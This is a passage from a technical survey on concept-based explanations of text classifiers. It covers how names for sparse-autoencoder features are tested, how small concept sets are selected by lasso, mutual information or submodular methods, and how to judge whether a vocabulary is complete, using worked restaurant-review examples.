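m is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts matching the name that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that match the name. q is the smaller of the share of all texts that don't match the name and the share that don't activate the feature. Suppose the feature's separation is 0.30, m is 0.85 and q is 0.9. The limit is (1 − 0.85) / 0.9, or about 0.17, so the name's separation is at least 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13. If m is only 0.70, the limit is 0.33, which is more than the feature's separation, so the name may have no predictive power. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very accurate names or very strong features, which is why the test on new texts matters.

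Replacing the 20 features with their names reduced R² by 0.06 on restaurant reviews but did not reduce it on speeches. The loss may come partly from replacing graded values with a plain "yes" or "no", partly from GPT-4o mini's scoring errors, and partly from aspects of a feature that its name doesn't cover.

The choice of name had a larger effect. The researchers generated ten names for each of 20 restaurant features and compared the best-fitting names with the worst-fitting ones. The best set reached an R² of 0.76 and the worst 0.61. The names for one feature included "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" and, roughly, "mentions an attempt by the restaurant to respond to a complaint". The first predicted ratings fairly well by itself, while the second had almost no relation to them.

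Ready-made names are particularly risky because they describe the texts someone else used to name the features. Carlson finds that these names are usually poor on other kinds of text, and so has a language model write new ones from the dataset being studied and test them on held-out texts. Jiang and colleagues searched for documents with a given property, such as a hesitant tone, and found that renaming the features improved results on texts similar to those used for the renaming. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) have a language model remove features whose descriptions look spurious or irrelevant before combining the rest into topics.

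Testing a name on new texts can show that it doesn't predict the label, but not whether the name or the feature is at fault. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes the same point about measures of feature interpretability, most of which depend on a one-sentence description. If the billing feature had been given only its second name, it would have failed the test, and the restaurant owner would never have learned that disputes about the bill go with low ratings. When a feature predicts well but its name doesn't, it is worth trying a few more names before dropping the feature.

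## How is a small set of concepts chosen from a large pool?

Language models and sparse autoencoders can produce thousands of candidate concepts, far more than anyone would read in an explanation. There are about 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 concepts from a pool of 500, so a program can't try them all. Most selection methods look for concepts that are discriminative but not redundant. They differ in how they measure and balance these two properties.

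### Measuring discriminativeness

For a yes/no concept and two labels, the simplest measure is the difference in class rates:

difference = P(φ = 1 | positive) − P(φ = 1 | negative)

If 10% of positive reviews and 60% of negative ones complain about the service, the difference is −0.5. The sign shows which label the concept is associated with, and the size shows how well the concept separates the two labels.

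Mutual information measures how much the concept score reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(c; y) = Σ P(c, y) log₂ [P(c, y) / (P(c) P(y))]

The sum covers every combination of concept score c and label y. The result, in bits, is 0 if the score and the label are unrelated, and at most 1 if there are two equally common labels. Unlike the difference in class rates, it works with more than two labels or more than two possible scores.

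The two measures can disagree. In this invented example, half of the reviews are positive:

| Concept | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Difference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the service | 10% | 60% | −0.50 | 0.214 bits |
| Mentions food poisoning | 0% | 10% | −0.10 | 0.052 bits |
| Mentions wine | 55% | 45% | +0.10 | 0.007 bits |

Food poisoning and wine show the same difference in how often positive and negative reviews mention them, but food poisoning provides about seven times as much information about a review's sentiment. Every review that mentions food poisoning is negative, while a mention of wine predicts sentiment only slightly better than chance.

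### Measuring redundancy

The simple filters for proposed concepts measure redundancy by the cosine similarity of the names' embeddings. The alternative is to score both concepts on many texts and compute the correlation. For yes/no concepts, the correlation is:

r = (n₁₁ × n₀₀ − n₁₀ × n₀₁) / √(a₁ × a₀ × b₁ × b₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of texts that have both concepts, n₁₀ the number that have only the first, n₀₁ the number that have only the second, and n₀₀ the number that have neither. The first concept gets a₁ "yes" and a₀ "no" answers, and the second gets b₁ and b₀.

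Each pair below is redundant by one measure only. All the figures are invented, and each concept applies to 20 of 100 reviews.

| Pair | Similarity of names | Reviews with both | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Praises the red wine" and "praises the white wine" | 0.9 | 5 | 0.06 |
| "Food arrives cold" and "long wait for a table" | 0.2 | 17 | 0.81 |

A filter based on names would delete one of the two wine concepts because their names are nearly the same. This would lose information, since few diners praise both wines. The filter would keep both of the other concepts, an overwhelmed kitchen and a queue at the door, because their names have little in common, even though the two tend to occur on the same evenings.

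Correlation is therefore the better guide to whether a concept adds predictive information, but a high correlation between two concepts isn't always a good reason to delete one. Cold food and long waits may be correlated in reviews, but they are different problems for a restaurant owner, and the correlation might disappear once the restaurant hires another cook. Correlations can also be strongly negative, as with "praises the service" and "complains about the service", so a filter should use the absolute value.

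### Lasso and elastic net

The lasso, which HypotheSAEs uses to choose its 20 features, selects concepts while fitting the classifier. It looks for the weights that minimise:

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

There is one weight for each of the m candidates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To select k concepts, a program can:

1. Score every candidate on every training text and rescale the scores so that all candidates have the same spread. Otherwise, a concept on a scale from 0 to 100 would need only a tiny weight and would largely escape the penalty.
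2. Start with λ so high that every weight is zero.
3. Lower λ in small steps, refitting each time, until k weights are no longer zero.
4. Keep those k concepts and refit the classifier without the penalty, which had made their weights too small.

The lasso penalty produces weights of exactly zero because it pulls small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones. In a linear regression with uncorrelated concepts, it moves each weight towards zero by λ and stops at zero. If λ is 0.1, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 become 0.4, 0.1 and 0. A penalty on squared weights would shrink all three but make none exactly zero.

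With more than two labels, each concept has one weight per label. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) adds up the absolute values of each concept's weights and keeps the concepts with the highest totals.

The lasso's choice between strongly correlated concepts is unstable. Suppose that "food quality" and "tastiness" have identical scores on every review and that the best predictions require a total weight of 2. The regression can divide this weight in any way without changing a single prediction:

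| Weight of food quality | Weight of tastiness | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The lasso penalty is the same in all three rows, so the lasso does not favor any of them. In real data, the two concepts would differ on a few reviews, and those reviews would determine which concept the lasso keeps. With a different sample of reviews, it could easily keep the other one.

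The elastic net adds squared weights to the penalty:

λ × [α × Σ|w| + (1 − α) × Σw²]

The squared term is lowest in the middle row, so the elastic net tends to keep both concepts and divide the weight evenly. This makes the selection more stable but does not remove redundant concepts, which is probably why QA-Emb's list kept two near-duplicate questions about places.

A program can find unstable choices by repeating the lasso on 100 random resamples of the texts and counting how often the lasso selects each concept. If food quality appears in 55 of the resulting lists and tastiness in the other 45, either concept would work. The Bayesian search in BC-LLM provides similar counts.

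Sometimes several different sets of concepts can classify the same data accurately. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) built an artificial dataset of points in a plane, with 15 possible yes/no concepts and seven sets of these concepts that classify the points accurately. Their program generated many accurate models and picked 20 that differed as much as possible. The 20 models included six of the seven sets when the program compared concepts by the share of points on which they disagreed, but only one when it used cosine similarity. Brown and colleagues suggest showing several sets to an expert, who can choose the one that makes most sense.

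### Greedy selection by mutual information

Greedy forward selection builds the list one concept at a time:

1. Start with an empty list C.
2. For each remaining candidate c, compute I(c; y | C), the information that c adds about the label once the scores for C are known.
3. Add the candidate with the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has k concepts.

Choosing 20 concepts from 500 takes 9,810 of these calculations. If tastiness and food quality always have the same score, tastiness adds 0 bits once food quality is on the list, however discriminative tastiness is by itself.

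The difficulty is in estimating the added information. Ten yes/no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so 2,000 reviews provide about two per combination. One solution is to compare concepts only in pairs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this for images with a rule called "minimum redundancy maximum relevance", which adds the candidate with the highest value of:

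I(c; y) − average of I(c; c′) over the concepts c′ already chosen

Suppose food quality is already on the list and, using invented figures, that tastiness has 0.38 bits of information about the label and shares 0.60 bits with food quality. Its value is then 0.38 − 0.60 = −0.22. Service has less information about the label, 0.20 bits, but shares only 0.05 bits with food quality, so its value is 0.15 and it goes on the list.

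Forward selection can also miss concepts that are useful only in combination. For example, suppose half of positively worded reviews and half of negatively worded reviews are sarcastic, and sarcasm always reverses the literal meaning. "Uses positive words" and "is sarcastic" then each provide 0 bits of information about the label, but together they determine it. Forward selection has no basis for starting with either. Backward elimination would keep both, because it starts with the full pool and repeatedly removes the concept whose loss matters least. However, a classifier that only adds up weighted scores couldn't use this pair.

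*Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) compared forward selection with backward elimination on photographs of birds and celebrities, with concepts chosen separately for each photograph. Backward elimination was more accurate on both. On birds, it reached 76.1% accuracy with 6 of the 28 concepts, while the same network reached 75.3% with all 28.

They also asked 30 crowdworkers to choose the relevant concepts for 30 bird photographs each. At every list size, the network was less accurate when limited to the concepts people chose than when limited to random ones. People often chose "shape" and "bill length", which the program rarely selected, and avoided terms they didn't know, such as "nape color". This suggests that asking people which concepts look relevant is a poor substitute for testing the concepts, although the participants weren't necessarily bird experts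 and the test measured what helps this network, not what helps a person.

Some systems replace mutual information with a direct measure of the classifier's remaining errors. Barlier and Skrlj start with a classifier that uses only information outside the text, such as a book review's star rating, and then add features greedily. A text feature that just repeats the star rating therefore adds nothing.

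In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier, the "teacher", and try to reproduce its outputs with as few autoencoder features as possible. Each round fits the chosen features to the teacher's outputs and computes the remaining error R. It then adds the feature, with values c across all texts, that has the highest value of:

‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

This value is high if the feature tends to be active where the error is large and consistently in one direction. To save time, the program considers only features that are active on words the teacher relies on and the current selection misses.

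On AG News, an average of 94 selected features gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier with all 31,477 active features. On PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, 100 features reached 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for all 25,893. But the method also copies the teacher's mistakes. For example, if the teacher recognises spam by its links, the program will search for features that respond to links.

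### AutoQual

*AutoQual* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies greedy selection by mutual information to predicting how useful readers find an online review. It measures usefulness by helpful votes on Amazon and by clicks on Meituan, a Chinese platform for restaurants and other local services.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a language model from 2025, proposes candidate concepts by playing several roles, such as a critical user and a product manager, and by comparing high-quality reviews with low-quality ones. For each candidate, it then writes a short program or a prompt that scores the reviews.

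AutoQual uses a version of beam search, which develops several lists in parallel. It starts five lists, one from each of the five candidates that share the most mutual information with the target. Each list then grows to ten concepts by greedy selection, and the program keeps the list with the most information overall. This protects against a poor first choice, but each list still adds only its own best candidate at every later step. The language model then reviews the selected concepts and proposes new candidates to fill gaps, and the search starts again.

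For clothing reviews, the final ten concepts included the number of words, measurable details such as heel height, comparisons with other brands, and how well the item lasts after washing. The table shows how well a linear regression on ten such concepts ranked the reviews, compared with a small language model trained directly on the text. Scores are Spearman's rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

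| Reviews | Ten AutoQual concepts | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan restaurants | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| Phones | 0.699 | 0.698 |
| Office products | 0.665 | 0.693 |
| Clothing | 0.628 | 0.782 |
| Groceries | 0.719 | 0.677 |

Ten concepts were about as good as the full text for restaurants and phones, better for groceries, and much worse for clothing. The paper doesn't test other ways of selecting from the same pool, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. Removing the comparison of good and bad reviews lowered the correlation by an average of 0.054, so the quality of the candidates mattered.

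Meituan used five concepts from AutoQual and two that people added to rank reviews on its platform. In a three-week experiment in early 2025, users viewed 0.79% more reviews on average. This shows that the concepts were useful in practice, but the experiment didn't test the selection method.

### Submodular selection

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced a different way to avoid redundancy. Their system, LaBo, classifies images. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each label, and another model split them into short phrases. For each label, LaBo then chose a subset C of that label's pool S, usually 50 concepts, by maximising:

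F(C) = α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max sim(s, c)

The first sum adds up the discriminativeness D(c) of the chosen concepts. The second measures how well the chosen concepts cover the pool by adding up the similarity between each candidate s in the pool and the chosen concept most similar to it. A second concept about food adds little to this sum because the first already represents the food candidates well. The weights α and β set the balance between the two sums.

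LaBo measures similarity by comparing the concepts' names, so cold food and long waits wouldn't count as similar even though they often occur together. The same formula would work with correlations between the concepts' scores.

In an invented restaurant example, α = β = 1 and the pool has four concepts. Food quality and tastiness have a similarity of 0.9, every other pair has 0.1, and each concept has a similarity of 1 with itself.

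| Concept | Discriminativeness | F if chosen first | Gain after food quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food quality | 0.90 | 0.90 + 2.1 = 3.00 | – |
| Tastiness | 0.85 | 0.85 + 2.1 = 2.95 | 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95 |
| Service | 0.60 | 0.60 + 1.3 = 1.90 | 0.60 + 0.9 = 1.50 |
| Noise | 0.30 | 0.30 + 1.3 = 1.60 | 0.30 + 0.9 = 1.20 |

The greedy algorithm adds whichever concept raises F the most at each step. It first picks food quality, which has a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1. Adding tastiness next would improve coverage by only 0.1, because food quality already covers it at 0.9. Adding service improves coverage by 0.9 and raises F by 1.50, so the algorithm picks it second. Even noise would be a better second choice than tastiness. Ranking the concepts by discriminativeness alone would have selected food quality and tastiness, so the explanation would have been only about food.

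The result depends on the weights. If α were more than 3.2 times β, tastiness would beat service. Yang and colleagues chose the weights by testing accuracy on separate images.

### The 63% guarantee

In the example, tastiness would have raised F by 2.95 as the first concept but raises it by only 0.95 after food quality. A function is submodular if a concept never adds more to the value of a longer list than to the value of a shorter list contained in it.

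George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a lower bound for greedy selection in 1978. If F, the function that scores a list of concepts, is submodular, gives the empty list a score of 0, and never decreases when a concept is added, then greedy selection of k concepts reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest score that any list of k concepts can have.

The proof bounds the gap in F between the current list and the best list of k concepts. Adding all k concepts from the best list to the current one would close the gap, because extra concepts never lower F. Since gains shrink as the list grows, the gains from adding each of these concepts on its own sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. Greedy selection picks a concept that is at least as good, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k picks, at most (1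 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

LaBo's own score doesn't quite meet these conditions. Its coverage sum does, as long as no similarity is negative. The trouble is with discriminativeness, which LaBo defines as:

D(c) = Σ p(y | c) × log p(y | c)

Here p(y | c) is label y's share of the concept's total similarity to all labels. A concept that matches only one label has D = 0, the highest possible value. With ten labels, a concept that matches all of them equally has D = −log 10, or about −2.3. If adding that concept improves coverage by only 0.2, F changes by 0.2 − 2.3 = −2.1 with equal weights. As written, F can therefore decrease when a concept is added, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a function that never decreases.

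Adding the logarithm of the number of labels to every D(c) fixes this by making all the values zero or higher. Every candidate's gain rises by the same amount, so the greedy algorithm picks the same concepts as before. The 63% guarantee applies to the adjusted score.

Mutual information doesn't always qualify either. Adding a concept never lowers it, but the gains don't always shrink as the list grows. In the sarcasm example, "is sarcastic" adds no information to an empty list but adds a full bit once the list contains "uses positive words". Gains always shrink if the concepts are independent of each other within each label, but this is rarely true of reviews.

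Even when the guarantee applies, it only covers F. A list can have the highest possible F and still predict badly, for instance if D is inaccurate. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* that this happens when there are few labelled examples. They added a third sum to LaBo's formula to reward concepts whose scores vary a lot between unlabelled images. This removed phrases such as "may not become apparent for years", which describe nothing visible. On photographs of skin conditions, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 53.2% with one labelled image per condition, but only from 80.8% to 81.0% with the full dataset.

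### Why discriminativeness favours leaky concepts

A concept that restates the label is as informative about it as a concept can be, so any method that maximises only discriminativeness will rank "the review is positive" first in sentiment classification.

The leaky concept also distorts the choice of other concepts. Once greedy selection has chosen it, every other concept adds 0 bits, so random errors in the estimates decide which concepts come next. The lasso can similarly give nearly all the weight to the leaky concept and leave useful concepts, such as service, at zero.

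Rewarding coverage doesn't solve this. Suppose "the review is positive" joins the four concepts in the restaurant example, with a discriminativeness of 1 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Food quality is still chosen first, but the leaky concept's low similarity to the others then helps give it a gain of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for service.

Leaky concepts must therefore be removed before selection begins. Yang and colleagues delete class names from the candidate phrases, while Wang and Paschke discard any phrase that contains one. Neither rule would remove a phrase like "a disappointing evening", which can reveal the class without naming it.

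### Which selector works best?

Most comparisons of selectors use images. The first two columns of the table below, from Yang and colleagues, show average accuracy over 11 datasets. The last three, from Wang and Paschke, cover everyday objects (CIFAR-10), human actions (UCF-101) and birds (CUB). All figures are percentages.

| Selector | One image per label | All images | Objects | Actions | Birds |
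|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 59.2 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 81.8 | 57.5 |
| Highest similarity to the images | 54.6 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 52.1 |
| Coverage or diversity only | 59.7 | 85.6 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 61.6 |
| Discriminativeness only | 61.0 | 85.3 | – | – | – |
| Submodular | 63.0 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 59.7 |
| Lasso | – | – | 92.3 | 85.4 | 65.8 |

Choosing the concepts most similar to the images worked worse than choosing at random in four of the five comparisons. Wang and Paschke suggest that choosing by similarity produces redundant lists. Submodular selection beat random choice in all five, but by only 0.6 points when LaBo had all the training images and 50 concepts per label. A random sample that large probably contains most of the concepts the classifier needs.

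How concepts are chosen matters more when the list is short. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), ranking concepts by how strongly they respond to the text beat random choice by 2.9 points with 1,000 concepts in one test, and by 27.7 points with 50 concepts in another. In a test on birds, Chen and colleagues' relevance-and-redundancy rule reached an F1 of about 34% with the first 8 concepts, compared with 3% for a random order, but there was no difference with all 112 concepts.

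The lasso has a large lead in the table, but its advantage could be smaller with another kind of classifier. Wang and Paschke use it in their own system, which arranges concepts in a decision tree. Each branch of the tree weights and adds concept scores, as the lasso does, so the lasso selects concepts that work well in almost exactly the calculation the classifier uses.

High accuracy is also weak evidence that the selected concepts mean anything. Wang and Paschke gave an ordinary bottleneck model 60 random phrases, each joining words from an English word list. It recognised everyday objects with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for 60 of LaBo's concepts. This is possible because the concept scores are similarities on a continuous scale, and enough of them together contain most of the information in the image's embedding, whatever the phrases mean. Nonsense phrases would probably be much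 less useful if a language model gave yes/no answers instead, since the answer would nearly always be "no".

There is much less evidence for text. Stammer and colleagues compared their method with random selection only on images, where random selection needed 231 concepts on average, compared with 145 for their method, and was still less accurate. The closest comparison outside images is in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026), which selects signals about the behaviour of language-model agents rather than concepts in texts. The lasso and a ranking by mutual information gave nearly the same success rate on two tasks. On a third, an online shopping task, the lasso had a success rate of 42.7% and the ranking 38.5%, but the ranking's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. The elastic net's success rate was within one percentage point of the lasso's on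 all three tasks, and it kept one to five more signals.

Scoring the reviews takes most of the computation, so it is worth trying several selectors on the same scores, such as the lasso, a greedy search and a few random draws. If the randomly drawn lists predict new reviews nearly as well as the others, the choice can depend on which concepts are easiest to understand.

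## How many concepts are enough?

With many selectors, someone has to set the number of concepts to keep. If it is too small, the scores lack information needed for the prediction. Keeping too many concepts makes the explanation too long to read, and high accuracy is then no longer good evidence that the concepts mean anything.

### Measuring completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, express completeness as a number. It is the share of a classifier's advantage over guessing that remains when only the concept scores are available:

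completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

A value of 1 means that the concept scores predict labels as accurately as the classifier, and 0 means that they do no better than guessing. To measure the accuracy of the concept scores, the researchers train a small network that converts them back into the classifier's internal numbers. The classifier's final layers then choose the label.

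One test classified film reviews as "positive" or "negative". The classifier was right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The accuracy using the four concepts was therefore 0.50 + 0.97 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.888, or 88.8%, which is 1.2 points below the classifier's accuracy.

Those four concepts provide more information than their number suggests. The method scores every stretch of ten words separately, so a 200-word review gets at least 80 scores. The concepts are also close to the labels. The most common words for one were "worst", "ever" and "movie", with "awful" and "waste" further down the list, while another had "excellent", "perfectly" and "wonderful". Completeness doesn't penalise this, so the leaky concept "the review is positive" would have a completeness of nearly 1 by itself.

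Completeness can also rise suddenly. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the label depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added to the vocabulary, then rises to 1. The simplest case is the pair from the previous section, "uses positive words" and "is sarcastic".

Completeness also depends on how the model combines the concept scores. Yeh and colleagues' network can learn that sarcasm reverses the meaning, so the pair gets a completeness of 1. A weighted sum can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which gives the pair a completeness of 0.5 at best.

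### How CT-CBM builds its vocabulary

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe CT-CBM, which keeps adding concepts until the vocabulary appears complete. It starts with an ordinary trained text classifier, such as one built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. It then has five steps:

1. **Tag.** Another language model, Gemma-2-9B, lists the main topics of every text in a few words.
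2. **Merge.** A clustering program groups topics with similar meanings, and Gemma names each group. For example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities".
3. **Score.** Each concept gets a score for importance and one for detectability, and the program multiplies the two.
4. **Start.** The program groups concepts that tend to occur in the same texts. It picks high-scoring concepts from different groups until 99% of the training texts have at least one.
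5. **Add.** In each round, the program adds one concept per group and trains two models. One predicts the label from the concepts alone. The other also has a side channel, a direct connection from the classifier's internal numbers to the label. The search ends when the first model reaches at least 95% of the second one's performance, and the program then removes the side channel.

Both scores in step 3 use the classifier's embeddings. The program computes a direction for each concept by subtracting the average embedding of texts without the concept from the average embedding of texts with it. Importance measures how closely this direction matches the numbers that most influence the classifier's prediction, averaged over the training texts.

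To measure detectability, the program marks the half of the texts that lie furthest in the concept's direction and computes the F1 score of these marks. This penalizes rare concepts. If 10% of reviews mention food poisoning, the program marks five times as many reviews as it should, even with a perfect ranking. Precision is then 20% and recall is 100%, so F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33. A concept that occurs in half of the reviews could reach 1.

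The table compares CT-CBM with C3M and CB-LLM, two systems from the section on asking for concepts once. All three use BERT. Each cell shows accuracy, with the number of concepts in brackets.

| Dataset | BERT without concepts | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 91.0% | 90.1% (41) | 90.0% (41) | 90.6% (12) |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 99.4% | 99.5% (63) | 99.3% (63) | 99.5% (18) |
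| Contract clauses | 95.6% | 97.0% (78) | 95.1% (78) | 96.1% (13) |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% (57) | 57.9% (57) | 56.7% (15) |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 91.6% (68) | 91.4% (68) | 92.7% (14) |

CT-CBM used 12 concepts on AG News, while the two methods it was compared with used 41 for about the same accuracy, but neither of those methods is designed to keep its list short. In this comparison, CT-CBM skipped its first two steps and selected from the concepts that C3M used, so the result shows that most of C3M's list was unnecessary for prediction. When both systems used CT-CBM's own topics, C3M kept 100 concepts and CT-CBM again kept 12, and both reached 91.1% accuracy.

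The grouping in step 4 accounts for much of the reduction. Without it, CT-CBM needed 19 concepts on AG News, 26 on DBpedia and 24 on film genres, and accuracy was slightly lower on all three. The importance score affected vocabulary size much less. When Bhan and colleagues replaced it with random numbers, ten runs on AG News averaged 13.5 concepts and 90.5% accuracy.

### Does equal accuracy mean that nothing is missing?

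The stopping rule is fairly loose. If the model with the side channel is right 91% of the time, the search can stop once the concepts alone reach 86.5%. The rule also compares CT-CBM with a version of itself rather than with the original classifier. On medical abstracts, CT-CBM's accuracy was only 90% of BERT's, so a comparison with BERT would probably have kept the search going.

Even an exact match would show only that the concept scores contain enough information to predict the label. CT-CBM learns to detect concepts and predict labels at the same time, and its scores are graded numbers, so training can adjust them to carry hints about the label. On AG News, it detected concepts with an F1 of only 0.745, yet its topic predictions were almost as accurate as BERT's.

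In one of the paper's examples, changing "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a business story changed the predicted topic to science and technology. According to the explanation, the story had moved from "financial terms" to "security and identification methods", but neither new word is about security. The concept may have a poor name, or its score may respond to technology news in general.

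There is also evidence that the scores partly measure the concepts they are named after. Correcting one concept score per text raised accuracy on AG News from 90.6% to 91.3%, and correcting four raised it to 91.8%. If the scores only encoded the label, correcting them would be more likely to lower accuracy.

Whether a concept list is complete also depends on the labels. Twelve concepts may be enough to sort news into four topics, but the same list could be useless for predicting which stories readers will share.

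### When AnyBottle stops

AnyBottle, the system that selects autoencoder features to imitate a teacher classifier, has several stopping rules. Stammer and colleagues end the search when any of these is true:

- No remaining candidate passes the filter or scores above a minimum.
- The accuracy on validation data, which the program sets aside for such checks, is close enough to the teacher's.
- Neither this accuracy nor the share of variation in the teacher's outputs that the features explain has improved for a set number of rounds.
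- The search reaches its maximum number of rounds.

The program then returns the list that had the best validation accuracy, which need not be the last one.

The teacher's accuracy limits how well the second rule works. In one test on AG News, the teacher was a very small language model that chose the topic directly and was right about 70% of the time. AnyBottle stopped at an average of 30 features and 70.5% accuracy, although a classifier with all 9,710 active features reached 88.3%. CT-CBM's side channel would be a better guide in such a case because it learns from the true labels.

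The size of the vocabulary also depends on how large a gap from the teacher is acceptable. On photographs of 15 kinds of machines, allowing a slightly larger gap reduced the average number of features from 143 to 89. On photographs of ten dog breeds, the larger gap made no difference because another rule ended the search first.

A single dataset can have several "complete" vocabularies of very different sizes. AnyBottle, with a better teacher, used 94 features on AG News to reach about the same accuracy as CT-CBM did with 12 concepts. One likely reason is that CT-CBM adapts its concept scores to the labels more freely, so each score can carry more information about them.

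The last concepts often add little accuracy. AnyBottle reached 95% of its final accuracy with about two thirds of its features on both AG News and PubMed-20k. On images, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found that accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts but was already reasonable with 50. A graph of accuracy against the number of concepts is therefore more informative than a single stopping point, because it shows how much accuracy each reduction would lose.

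### How many concepts can people use?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this with 125 people recruited online and a model that recognises scenes such as bedrooms. Each participant saw ten photographs and guessed which of four scenes the model had chosen for each one. Three groups first ticked the concepts they could see, such as "bed" or "lamp", from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and the program used their ticks to calculate a score for each scene. A fourth group saw example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

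| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took more time and missed more concepts with longer lists, but they predicted the model's answer about equally well with all three list lengths. The concepts had only a small advantage over the example photographs, and results varied a lot between participants, with standard deviations of more than 20 points.

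The participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the model's predictions each could account for. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. This is a sensible guide, but the first task didn't test longer lists, so the limit comes mainly from what people preferred. The task also required people to find the concepts themselves, which is harder than reading a finished explanation. But checking a concept in a long document probably takes longer than finding a lamp in a photograph.

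The limit applies to the concepts a person has to read, which can be far fewer than the whole vocabulary. AnyBottle's final classifier can use its concepts one at a time and stop when it is confident. It needed two concepts to recognise a photograph of a gorilla with 90% confidence, but 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear. For comparison, CQG-MBQA's explanations of why two texts are similar averaged 449 questions. Someone who wants to check AnyBottle's whole model still has to read every concept.

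### The same model, explained with different examples

A short list of concepts can still be misleading if the examples used to produce it are unsuitable. Some methods explain an existing classifier by running it on a separate set of examples labelled with concepts, then finding the concepts that best predict its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this twice for the same scene classifier, using two collections of labelled photographs.

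With one collection of photographs, the top concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while with the other they were plaything and road. A cornfield was associated with field, plant, sky and streetlight using the first collection, and with tire, sky, dog, water and signboard using the second. The collections contained different things. For example, dogs appeared in 12% of the photographs in one and 0.5% in the other.

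The model's representation of the same concept could also differ between collections. For 32 concepts that were common enough to study, the researchers computed a direction in the model's internal numbers from each collection. Both directions generally detected the concept well, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.078, so they were almost unrelated.

These results come from images, but the statistical problem is the same for text. If few restaurant reviews in a collection mention noise, a regression may leave noise out even though the classifier relies on it elsewhere. A vocabulary that seems complete for reviews from one city should therefore be checked for completeness again before it is used for another city. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the classifier's training data.

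### Why random words can work

When a vocabulary is large, accuracy can't show whether its concepts are meaningful. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random phrases of one to five English words. They scored each phrase by how similar its embedding was to the photograph's embedding, a list of 512 numbers.

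With 512 phrases, the nonsense vocabulary was as accurate as the GPT-3 vocabulary for recognising 200 bird species. Its accuracy was not much lower with 256 phrases but fell sharply with 64. This fits Wang and Paschke's result with random phrases, described in the previous section.

Linear algebra explains why. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, e₁ and e₂, and that the best classifier computes 2e₁ − e₂. For a text with the embedding (3, 1), the result is 5. Two nonsense phrases can produce the same result (the numbers are invented):

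| Phrase | Its embedding | Score on this text | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Purple ladder" | (1, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Tuesday triangle" | (1, −1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The contributions add up to 5, and the same weights work for every other text, because 0.5(e₁ + e₂) + 1.5(e₁ − e₂) = 2e₁ − e₂. In the explanation, "Tuesday triangle" would be the main reason the text got its label.

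In general, the scores are s = Pe, where each row of the table P is the embedding of one phrase. If there are at least as many independent phrases as numbers in the embedding, the original can be recovered exactly:

e = P⁺s

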